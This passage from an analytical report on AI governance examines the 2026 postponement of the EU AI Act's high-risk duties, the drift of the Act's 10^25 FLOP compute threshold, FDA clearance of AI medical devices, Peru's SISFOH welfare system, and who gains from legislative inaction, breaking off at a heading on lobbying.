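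National governments were late too. By August 2, 2025, each had to name a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale and can impose fines, and a notifying authority, which approves the organizations, called notified bodies, that carry out independent assessments. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that most governments were behind schedule a week before the deadline. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act had entries for only 8 of the 27 member states. An undated version of the list, in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, also has eight entries and marks three of them as awaiting a final national decision. More governments have acted since, including Germany's.

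The delays in writing standards and in setting up national authorities made each other worse. A company that sells facial recognition may assess its own system if it follows harmonised standards. Without standards it needs a notified body to do the assessment, and many countries had no authority ready to approve one. The maker of CV-sorting software could assess itself with or without standards, but it might still have been unsure whether a particular product counted as high-risk. The Act had given the Commission until February 2026 to publish guidelines on that question, and they were still a draft in mid-June, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

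### From the proposal to the regulation

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. According to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems would have applied six months (Annex III) or twelve months (Annex I) after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids to compliance were available. Without that confirmation, the duties would still have applied from December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems.

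The Council, which represents the member governments, and the Parliament made these latest dates the only dates. This let companies plan without guessing when the Commission would act, but lawmakers gave up any chance of an earlier start. Had the Commission confirmed in December 2026 that the standards were ready, the rules on hiring and credit software would have applied from June 2027. Industry groups disagreed about the change. CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Meta, asked for the fixed dates. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the start to depend on the standards, and two telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place.

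The Council agreed on its position on March 13, 2026, and the Parliament adopted its own on March 26. Negotiators expected a deal in late April but disagreed over the Annex I list of product laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal on May 7. The Parliament approved the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29, and it appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

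An EU regulation comes into force on the twentieth day after publication unless its text sets another date. For this one, that would have been August 13, eleven days after the high-risk duties were due to begin. The lawmakers cited urgency and chose the third day instead, so the regulation came into force on July 27.

### What moved, what stayed and what lawmakers added

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date now |
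|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including extra ones for models above a compute threshold | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
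| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No such ban | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

A bank therefore has 16 more months before the high-risk rules apply to its credit-scoring software, but it has had to tell customers about its chatbots since August.

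The regulation also changed the Act's requirements, mostly by loosening them. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to support that knowledge and don't have to guarantee any particular level. A feature that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product no longer counts as having a safety function. The regulation moved AI in machinery from the main high-risk regime to the EU's machinery law, where the Commission has to add equivalent requirements by August 2028.

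A company can decide that its system poses no significant risk, and is therefore exempt from the duties, even if the system is used for a purpose on the Annex III list. The Commission wanted to stop requiring these companies to register such systems in a public EU database. Civil society groups objected, and the lawmakers rejected the proposal, though the final text shortens the registration.

### Systems that stay exempt

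The new dates will have effects beyond 16 months because of grandfathering, which exempts products already on the market when a rule begins to apply. Under Article 111(2) of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market before the start date has to meet the duties only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The Act's bans still apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

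The 2024 Act already contained this exemption, with August 2, 2026 as the cut-off for both groups of systems. The cut-off for Annex III systems moved by 16 months, as did the start date for their duties. The cut-off for AI in products moved by two years, to August 2028, although the start date for its duties moved by only one year.

The exemption covers a type and model of system, not individual copies. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the regulation, a company that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling others of the same design with no new obligations. A company that sells its first copy on December 1, 2027 could therefore still be selling an exempt product in the 2030s. Any estimate of the effect should count models, since a single exempt model may have thousands of buyers.

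Suppose that companies put 100 new high-risk models on the EU market each month. This figure is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. The postponement then adds

100 × 16 = 1,600

exempt models, on top of those that the original date would have exempted anyway. Suppose also that companies significantly redesign a fifth of the remaining exempt models each year from December 2027, which brings those models under the Act. After three years the number still exempt is

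1,600 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 820

About half the effect of a 16-month delay would thus remain at the end of 2030. The result depends heavily on the redesign rate. If companies redesigned only 5 percent of the models each year, about 1,370 would still be exempt, compared with 200 if they redesigned half. The deadline for public authorities would lower the total. If 400 of the 1,600 models were for public authorities, those 400 would have to comply by August 2030, and about 614 of the other 1,200 would still be exempt that December.

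Companies' reactions could raise or lower the number. Some will hurry products to market before December 2027, which would raise the monthly figure. Others may put off improvements to keep an exemption, so products under this rule could be redesigned less often than software in general. But companies also replace AI models quickly and withdraw old products, and a system that nobody sells or uses is no longer a concern.

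It is also uncertain what counts as a significant change. The recitals of the 2024 Act equate it with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by whether the provider foresaw the change in the first conformity assessment. Exempt systems have never had one, so supervisors lack that point of comparison. A company that swaps the language model inside its hiring tool for a newer one has probably made a significant change, but monthly retraining on fresh data is harder to classify. If supervisors treat such updates as significant changes, systems will quickly lose the exemption. The number of exempt systems may never be known, because the duty to register high-risk systems does not apply to them.

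An exempt system still has to obey other laws. A rejected job applicant can sue under discrimination law, and data protection law limits fully automated decisions. The Commission's overview describes these protections as insufficient for the specific problems of AI, since it is often impossible to find out why a system reached its result. The applicant would have to prove discrimination without the documentation and logs that the Act would have required.

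### Drift, nondecision or open decision

Lawmakers postponed the rules by changing the text, so the postponement is not policy drift. It may prolong drift in older laws, though, because employers will use more hiring software while discrimination law that predates the software remains the main protection.

It is not a nondecision in the usual sense either, because opponents of the delay got their question before both institutions and lost. The European Parliament's record of its vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), shows 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining. These figures do not measure support for the delay alone, because the same text contained the ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent. A member who wanted the ban but opposed the delay could not express both positions in that vote.

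When Congress does nothing, no federal AI law appears, but if the EU's lawmakers had done nothing, the high-risk duties would have applied on August 2, 2026. Those who wanted a delay therefore had to win open, recorded votes before that date. The deadline also put pressure on the negotiators. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, complained of "artificial time pressure" in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026). It wanted lawmakers to settle the dates first and then examine properly whether the Act worked.

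But earlier inaction had narrowed the choice. By the time anyone voted, the standards were missing and most national authorities were not in place. Bachrach and Baratz thought that a demand for change could survive every earlier obstacle and still fail during implementation, and something like that happened here. The supporters of the high-risk duties won in 2024. Committees and ministries then failed to prepare, and in 2026 that failure became the main argument for postponing the duties, so postponement was already likely before the June vote.

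The inaction in that earlier stage was most probably what McConnell and 't Hart call reluctant, meaning that the bodies responsible lacked the means to finish in time. The standards slipped by about 20 months between the first deadline and the latest target, and lawmakers moved the Annex III duties by 16. If the delay had mainly been a favour to companies, there would be no reason for the two figures to be so close. Some evidence supports a more calculated explanation. EDF (2026), a briefing from the European Disability Forum, describes pressure from technology companies and diplomatic pressure as background to the reforms. But pressure for a delay doesn't show that anyone slowed the standards down. Evidence of that would be minutes or drafts in which particular participants obstructed the work.

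There were realistic alternatives, so it goes too far to say that lawmakers had no choice:

- The Commission could have written common specifications, a substitute for harmonised standards that the Act allows when the standards bodies miss a deadline.
- It could have taken governments to court for not naming their authorities. Thirty-one organizations asked it to use its powers in a 2025 letter that the digital rights group epicenter.works published, and warned that every further delay put people's rights at risk.
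- Lawmakers could have postponed the duties only for systems that need a notified body, and kept the date for those whose makers assess themselves.
- They could have let the duties begin and held back the fines.

The Act had used the last of these methods for general-purpose models. Duties for these models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines, although nobody had requested harmonised standards for them. Companies could use a voluntary code of practice instead. The comparison is imperfect because relatively few companies make such models and the Commission alone enforces their rules, whereas the high-risk rules cover far more companies and depend on 27 national systems. Still, the example shows that a lack of standards does not by itself make a start date impossible.

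### Judgments of the delay

In June, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, also considered the extension reasonable. The case for the extension is strongest for systems that need an independent assessment, because a company cannot get one if no body exists to carry it out. For other systems, the problem was cost and uncertainty, since firms would have had to design their own ways of complying and perhaps replace them once the standards appeared.

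Critics answered that the people the rules were meant to protect would bear the consequences of a delay they had done nothing to cause. The European consumer organization BEUC objected to the delay and to several of the looser rules that came with it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, called the package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". That description doesn't fit the delay well, since the duties remain law and have firm dates. But the grandfathering rules do support a narrower complaint, that some protection is lost for years and not just for 16 months.

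The Commission estimated that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year, out of up to €429.5 million from the whole package. More than half of that total, €222.75 million, came from its plan to drop the duty on staff knowledge. Lawmakers softened that duty but kept it. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. Such an assessment would normally have estimated what job applicants and borrowers stood to lose. The EU's own guidelines call for one whenever the Commission can choose between policy options, and here it could choose between at least its own trigger and the fixed dates.

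The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, offers a third judgment. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. The new treatment of machinery and the narrower idea of a safety function do matter to the companies they affect. But she is largely right about hiring, credit and exam software, because most of the requirements will be the same in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026. Someone who thinks the requirements are sound can agree with her on this and draw the opposite conclusion, that lawmakers should have spent the time on standards and enforcement.

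Both readings depend on how the EU uses the 16 months. The regulation requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring systems after they are sold by September 2, 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. The standards have no binding deadline, only a recital that the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time". If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless the Parliament and Council pass another postponement. On the assumptions above, each month of a second delay would exempt another 100 models.

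## Measuring how far an unchanged rule has drifted

The July 2026 regulation moved the start dates for the AI Act's high-risk rules but left the Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models unchanged. Officials presume that such a model poses a systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Lawmakers agreed on that figure in December 2023, and the largest training runs have grown much larger since. The threshold is therefore a good candidate for policy drift, and unlike for most rules, there is enough data to test whether it has drifted.

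### Drift, conversion or layering

Before measuring drift, an analyst has to rule out other kinds of change. In *From Metaphors to Measures* (2014), the political scientists Philip Rocco and Chloe Thurston proposed observable indicators for doing so. The indicators cover how ambiguous the rule was, how institutions shape the change, what the agents of change can do, and what the outcome is. Applying them to Hacker's grid and definitions gives the following values.

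| Indicator | Drift | Conversion | Layering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the rule | Little room for a new reading, or room that nobody uses | Wording that can serve more than one purpose | Old wording may be perfectly clear |
| Institutions | Veto points stop an update, or those who could update the rule don't | Judges or officials can reinterpret the rule without the legislature | Adding a rule is easier than repealing one |
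| Agents of change | They can keep the rule as it is, or neglect it | They can redirect it | They can add to it but not remove it |
| Outcome | Same text and reading, different effects | Same text, new purpose | Old text in force beside a new one |

Drift and conversion can seldom be told apart by outcome alone, because both leave the rule's text unchanged. The best evidence is a dated act of reinterpretation, such as a ruling, a guidance note or an internal instruction. The case is probably conversion if the effects changed only after that act, and it is drift if they changed while officials went on applying the rule as before.

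The EU threshold is an exact number, but what counts towards it is ambiguous. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) ask how to count compute when a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. The total could be 10^26, or it could be 10^25 if only the largest component counts, which is the default they recommend. They would also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training data, although they note that Recital 111 of the Act lists this among the activities that count. Officials could therefore considerably change which models meet the threshold while keeping the same number, which would be conversion. But most of the change since 2023 comes from the growth and improvement of training itself, so it is drift.

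### Coverage and excess

Two measures describe how well a rule's text still fits its purpose. Coverage is the share of the cases its makers had in mind that the text still reaches. Excess is the share of the cases the text reaches that its makers did not have in mind. Suppose that lawmakers wanted to reach 20 models, and that their rule now reaches 25, of which 15 are among the 20:

coverage = 15 ÷ 20 = 75 percent

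excess = 10 ÷ 25 = 40 percent

Coverage and excess are what statisticians call sensitivity and false discovery rate when they judge medical tests. An analyst should report both, because either one is easy to improve at the other's expense. For example, a law that applied to every model would have perfect coverage, and a law that applied only to one obviously dangerous model would have no excess.

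Both measures depend on what the rule's makers had in mind. Evidence of this should date from when the rule was adopted, since people who describe a rule's purpose years later often have a stake in the answer. There are four kinds of such evidence for the EU threshold.

The enacted text is the strongest. It ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 10^25 figure only creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it.

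Recital 111 describes training compute as an approximation of what a model can do and says that the threshold should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, so lawmakers evidently did not regard 10^25 as a natural boundary.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate regime for general-purpose models. According to CERRE (2025), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, the Act's original design defined AI systems in technologically neutral terms and by their context of use. After models such as ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, lawmakers responded by adding a parallel regime that relies on compute.

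Finally, an analyst can list the cases the rule would have reached on the day of the deal. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates training compute from published details or, when those are missing, from test scores. It lists four models from 2023 at or above 10^25, with estimates from 1.0 × 10^25 to 5.0 × 10^25: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. This supports Erben and colleagues' view that the threshold was probably set to capture the best models of its time.

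President Biden's 2023 reporting order, since revoked, used the American figure, 10^26, when no known model had reached it. The officials who chose it apparently meant to cover the next generation of models. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule issued in January 2025 and withdrawn that May, used the same figure, as do California's and New York's frontier safety laws.

### How many models exceed each line

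Epoch AI's published count, which runs to mid-2025, lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that it believed were below that threshold but could not rule out. Only two had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Eight of the 33 had no estimate, so a few of those may also have exceeded 10^26.

Forecasts are available for later dates. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects spending on the largest training run, the number of notable models and how compute is spread among them. Another forecast is *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

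| Line | Date | Models above it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | December 2023 | 4 | Estimates by Epoch AI |
| 10^25 | Mid-2025 | 33, and up to 22 more | Estimates by Epoch AI |
| 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | Forecast by GovAI |
| 10^26 | Mid-2025 | 2, and up to 8 more | Estimates by Epoch AI |
| 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) | Forecast by Epoch AI |
| 10^26 | 2030 | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) | Forecast by Epoch AI |

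The estimates leave out unannounced models, and Epoch AI counts all variants built on the same training run as one model, so the true totals are higher. The forecasts are also very uncertain. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would pass 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026, and their interval ran from 25 to 2,007.

If the median forecast is right, about as many models stand above 10^26 now as stood above 10^25 in mid-2025. Growth in training compute gives nearly the same interval. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it takes

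log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.4 years

for the frontier to grow tenfold. Replacing 10^25 with 10^26 would therefore put the rule back where it was some 17 months earlier.

### Larger runs and rising excess

In December 2023 the EU line stood at a fifth of the largest known run. Three years of fivefold growth would take that run from 5 × 10^25 to

5 × 10^25 × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 6 × 10^27

and leave the line at about one six-hundredth of the frontier. The real gap may be smaller, because developers do not always make the next model bigger. One of the analyses in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because it put its effort into further training of a smaller model. But the direction is clear.

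To turn this into a figure for excess, an analyst needs a working definition of "most advanced". Epoch AI's forecast treats a model as near the frontier if it used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. In mid-2025 the largest run was Grok-3's, which puts the cut-off at 4.6 × 10^25. Of the 25 listed models with estimates, six pass it: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The other 19 were above the legal line but no longer near the frontier:

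excess = 19 ÷ 25 = 76 percent

By the same test, none of the four 2023 models was excess. If all eight models without estimates were near the frontier, the mid-2025 figure would fall to 19 ÷ 33, or 58 percent, and if none were, it would rise to 82 percent. Errors in the estimates have a limited effect because most of the 19 models are well below the cut-off. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

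The list is cumulative, so it includes models that people have largely stopped using. Counting only models still on the market would give a lower figure and a better measure of the burden on companies, which has become heavier recently. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers above the threshold must notify the Commission, test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

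A threshold that covers too many models also takes up the regulator's time. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 because they think 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the authorities to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

### Better training and falling coverage

The effect of the same fixed threshold also drifts the other way. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less compute, through better data, better algorithms and more efficient ways of using one model to train another. A strong model can then stay below the threshold.

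DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, is a clear example. Erben and colleagues give a formula for estimating training compute from a model's design: six operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

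6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU threshold, yet on many standard tests the model did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, more than eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3.

The usual estimate of this trend comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 language models. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is almost threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sets it beside two others, a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a study of open models that found around threefold. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer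 who trains a model today with just under 10^26 FLOP can match a model that took

10^26 × 3 × 3 = 9 × 10^26

two years ago. The older model would have been nine times over the American line, and its equal today escapes it.

Newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho puts the rate at about tenfold a year once all training is included, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares only the models that reached each level with the least compute. Its headline figure depends on weights the author assigned by judgment.

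| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where it comes from | Two-year-old run that 10^26 FLOP would match now | FLOP now needed to match a two-year-old run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | Older estimates | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 10^28 | 10^24 |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | 2.5 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^22 |
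| 60-fold | MIRI | 3.6 × 10^29 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The rates at the bottom of the table should not be taken literally. Ho points out that a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and that this seems too much for two fairly similar designs. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Developers can also train models to do well on tests without making them equally good at real work.

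Ho cautions that some improvements help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds for recent improvements, small developers gain less from them than the averages suggest, and coverage falls more slowly than the table implies.

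A known model makes a better test than a projection. Grok-3 appeared in February 2025, about 1.8 years ago, and used 4.6 times the American threshold. A developer could match it today from just below that threshold if efficiency has improved by more than

4.6^(1 ÷ 1.8) ≈ 2.3

times a year. Nearly all of Ho's range is above that. To match it from below the EU line would take about 8.4-fold a year, which is under his best guess. So the strongest publicly known model of early 2025 may by now have equals that no threshold reaches.

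Coverage for the EU line is harder to calculate, because nobody publishes a full list of models by ability. Epoch AI's search gives a rough figure. It looked for language models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three known to be at or above the line, which ties the search to the abilities lawmakers knew in 2023. If all 22 of the doubtful models are as able as that but fall below the line, then

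coverage = 33 ÷ (33 + 22) = 60 percent

This could be too low, since some of the 22 may be above the line after all. It could also be too high, since the 22 do not include strong models that are clearly below it.

### Reasoning at run time

Since late 2024, developers have also improved results by having a model do more computation on each question, for example by writing out long chains of reasoning or producing many answers and choosing the best. This run-time compute is used after release, each time somebody uses the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the EU threshold with Biden's revoked order and finds that neither attached any duty to run-time compute. Recital 111 counts activities that enhance a model before deployment, so even a generous reading would exclude later use. California's law counts further training after the first training run, but not use.

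*Beyond Training* uses hypothetical figures to illustrate how large the gap could be. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 FLOP of training if the model does enough computation at run time. That hundredfold difference would take a model from the American threshold to well below the European one.

This substitution has a limit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that, for tasks a model can already manage with enough run-time compute, adding more of it is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. But more reinforcement learning also lets models do things that no amount of run-time compute would have made possible, so a developer with a weak model cannot reach the frontier by adding run-time compute alone.

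Run-time compute also makes coverage harder to define. A model that is ordinary when it answers at once may be dangerous when someone pays for it to work on one problem for hours, but a rule about models has to treat both uses alike. An analyst should state how much run-time compute a comparison allows and test models on both sides of the rule's threshold with the same amount.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

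The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows most new medical devices onto the market because they resemble older ones. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, a maker can avoid the full approval process by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, known as the predicate. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the statute. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court explained that Congress created it to keep makers of existing devices from having a monopoly while newcomers waited for approval, and to get improvements to patients quickly.

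A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. Small differences can add up over a chain of such comparisons, so a rule for near-copies can end up admitting something quite new. By July 2025 the FDA's public list had more than 1,200 devices that use AI, and nearly all had come through 510(k).

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced these chains for the AI devices the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device in the chain to the next. The researchers found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI.

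*How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (2021), by Eric Wu and colleagues, reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices from 2015 to 2020. The makers of 126 devices had tested the AI only on data that had already been collected. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, which follows patients from the start, and 93 of the 130 summaries did not report testing at more than one site. The summaries are short and the FDA also sees confidential material, so the actual evidence may be better than the summaries show.

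Because 510(k) is a shortcut, one way to measure its drift is the share of devices using it that Congress did not have in mind. Muehlematter's figure of more than a third is a starting point. It would overstate that share where AI does the same job as the older software, only better, since Congress wanted to speed up improvements. It also leaves out cases in which both devices use AI but for different tasks. A better estimate would require comparing each pair of devices and judging whether the new one raises safety questions that the old one did not.

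Makers can meet a higher standard. In 2018 the FDA used a separate route for new kinds of device to authorise IDx-DR, which detects a diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. The maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites.

Rocco and Thurston's indicators give a mixed result. "Substantially equivalent" is open wording, and FDA staff decide what it covers in each case, which points to conversion. The technology also changed while staff went on asking the same question about each new device, which points to drift. In 2022 Congress added a layer by letting makers agree in advance with the FDA on how they may update a device. Calling all of this drift would hide the decisions officials made.

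### A case that looks like drift

Peru's welfare system shows how easily conversion can be mistaken for drift. In *AI drifting and converting emergency policies*, Gualdi and Ong (2025) studied SISFOH, the system the government used to decide who was poor. They call it an AI system, and several welfare programmes relied on it. It sorted households into "not poor", "poor" and "very poor" from data such as income, electricity use, private health insurance and vehicle ownership.

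When the pandemic began, Peru's government offered a single payment of 380 soles, about $110, to urban households that SISFOH classed as poor or very poor. Many people who had just lost their incomes still counted as "not poor". Officials kept the categories because changing them would have meant rebuilding a system that much of the state depended on. A Peruvian government audit found that errors affected nearly 10 percent of recipients. That figure combines people who were wrongly paid with people who were wrongly left out, so it can't be used to tell how common either error was. This stage fits drift because the categories stayed the same but had new effects as the world changed.

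Later payments went to many more people, although SISFOH still worked in the same way. This was conversion, because officials deliberately changed the system's purpose from excluding people to including them, and could describe how they did so. They used its data on who was not poor to find people to help, a practice one former minister called "reverse targeting". For informal workers, they started with the national identity register, removed everyone who still had a formal job and paid the rest. Someone who looked only at the rules and the results would mistake this for more drift, this time towards generosity. The additional payments were new measures, and so layers.

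The evidence is six interviews from late 2022, with three former ministers, a former deputy minister and two senior civil servants. They knew the decisions first hand but also had an interest in presenting them as adaptation under pressure. Gualdi and Ong conclude that the AI was itself a source of both drift and conversion. The interviews support the more modest claim that the cost of rebuilding a central system discouraged officials from changing it, an effect that a large paper register might also have had.

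### Whose purpose?

Coverage and excess both assume that a rule had a purpose, and people can dispute that. Hundreds of legislators voted for the AI Act, for different reasons. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made the general point about statutes in the title of a 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*. Erben and colleagues, for example, ask what the compute threshold is for. It could be meant to identify whichever models are ahead at the time, or every model that reaches a particular level of ability.

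Choosing a different purpose for the rule reverses the conclusion about drift. The table applies each purpose to Epoch AI's list for mid-2025, using the definitions above. The figures for keeping up with the frontier exclude the eight models without estimates.

| Line | If the purpose is to reach models near the frontier | If the purpose is to reach every model as able as those of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
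| 10^25 | Coverage 100 percent, excess 76 percent | Coverage about 60 percent, excess near zero |
| 10^26 | Coverage 33 percent, excess zero | Coverage 4 to 18 percent, excess near zero |

The EU threshold is too low for someone who wants it to follow the frontier and too high for someone who worries about a fixed level of danger, who would find the increase that Erben and colleagues propose even worse. The 100 percent in the table is also partly a product of the method, which identifies frontier models by their compute and so would miss an efficient one.

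The Act's wording favours the first of these purposes, since it refers to "the most advanced" models without fixing a date. The reason for regulating at all supports a fixed level, because a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2023 can still do so after better models appear, unless defences have improved. Recital 111 does not settle the matter, because it provides for adjustments for better algorithms, which call for a lower number, and for better hardware, which tends to call for a higher one.

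The change in a rule's effects can be measured without settling this dispute. Hacker defines drift by comparing a rule's effects at two dates, without reference to its purpose. Similarly, one can show that the minimum wage buys less without knowing what Congress thought it should buy. The EU threshold covered four models from three companies in December 2023, and 33 models from twelve companies, including Saudi Aramco, ByteDance and Mistral, by mid-2025. Whether that change was a failure depends on the rule's purpose, so an analyst who calls it one should say which purpose they have chosen and give the figures for the other.

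## Working out who gains and who loses from inaction

When the effects of an unchanged rule shift, some people gain and others lose. Sometimes the people who gained kept the rule from changing, but their gain alone doesn't show that they did. Legislatures also leave rules alone because they lack the votes or the time to change them, and that can benefit people who had nothing to do with it.

A group can also benefit from a rule before it starts blocking changes to it, as employers did with the 1974 exemption for health plans they financed themselves. An analyst who inferred the employers' influence from their gains would date that influence too early.

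### Four steps

1. List the groups that the default affects. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, summarise a warning from the economist George Stigler: firms with a large stake in a rule have more reason to influence it than consumers who each have a small one. A list that starts from lobbying registers will therefore miss most of the losers. It's safer to start from the rule, and ask who would have to behave differently and who is on the receiving end.
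2. Estimate what the default is worth to each group against a named alternative. The answer often changes with the alternative.
3. Compare the estimate with what each group asks for, in public and through its lobbyists. A mismatch may mean that the estimate is wrong, or that the group expects a different alternative from the one the analyst picked.
4. Look for a documented act of blocking before claiming cause, such as an objection, a letter or a sponsor's account of why a bill was dropped. Without one, the finding is only that the group benefited.

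### Inaction compared with what?

The American default in late 2026 is a mixture of state AI laws and general law, with no federal safety statute. Congress could replace this default in at least three ways. The table shows how each group would probably fare under inaction compared with each alternative. "Worse" means the group would be better off under the alternative.

| Group | Ban on state AI laws, no federal standard | Federal standard that replaces state laws | Federal minimum that states may exceed |
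|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, counting only the cost of rules | Inaction is worse | Inaction is worse, unless the standard is strict | Inaction is better |
| Small companies that sell in many states | Inaction is worse | Inaction is worse | Little difference if the minimum exempts them |
| State legislators and attorneys general | Inaction is better | Inaction is better | Little difference |
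| People an AI system might harm, in a state with AI laws | Inaction is better | Depends on the standard | Inaction is slightly worse |
| People an AI system might harm, in a state without them | Little difference | Inaction is worse | Inaction is worse |

So there is no single answer to whether AI companies gain from federal inaction. It also depends on what they expect Congress to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $10 million a year on complying with state laws. A bare ban would cut this to nothing, a replacement standard would cost $6 million, and a federal minimum on top of state laws would cost $14 million. If the developer thinks that Congress, once it acts, would choose these with probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent, it expects to pay, in millions of dollars,

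0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 14 = 6.6

This is less than 10, so the developer wants Congress to act. Then an election removes any chance of a bare ban and raises the chance of the federal minimum to 60 percent:

0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 14 = 10.8

The developer now prefers inaction, even though its costs under each rule have not changed. A company that lobbied for a federal law in 2025 and stalls one in 2027 may have changed only its forecast, so evidence about what a company wants should include its date.

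A developer may favour binding safety rules despite the compliance costs, because it fears that a rival's accident would discredit the whole industry or because it could meet the rules more easily than smaller rivals. Stigler thought that regulation often serves the companies it regulates. If so, an established firm can lose from inaction.

### Lobbying

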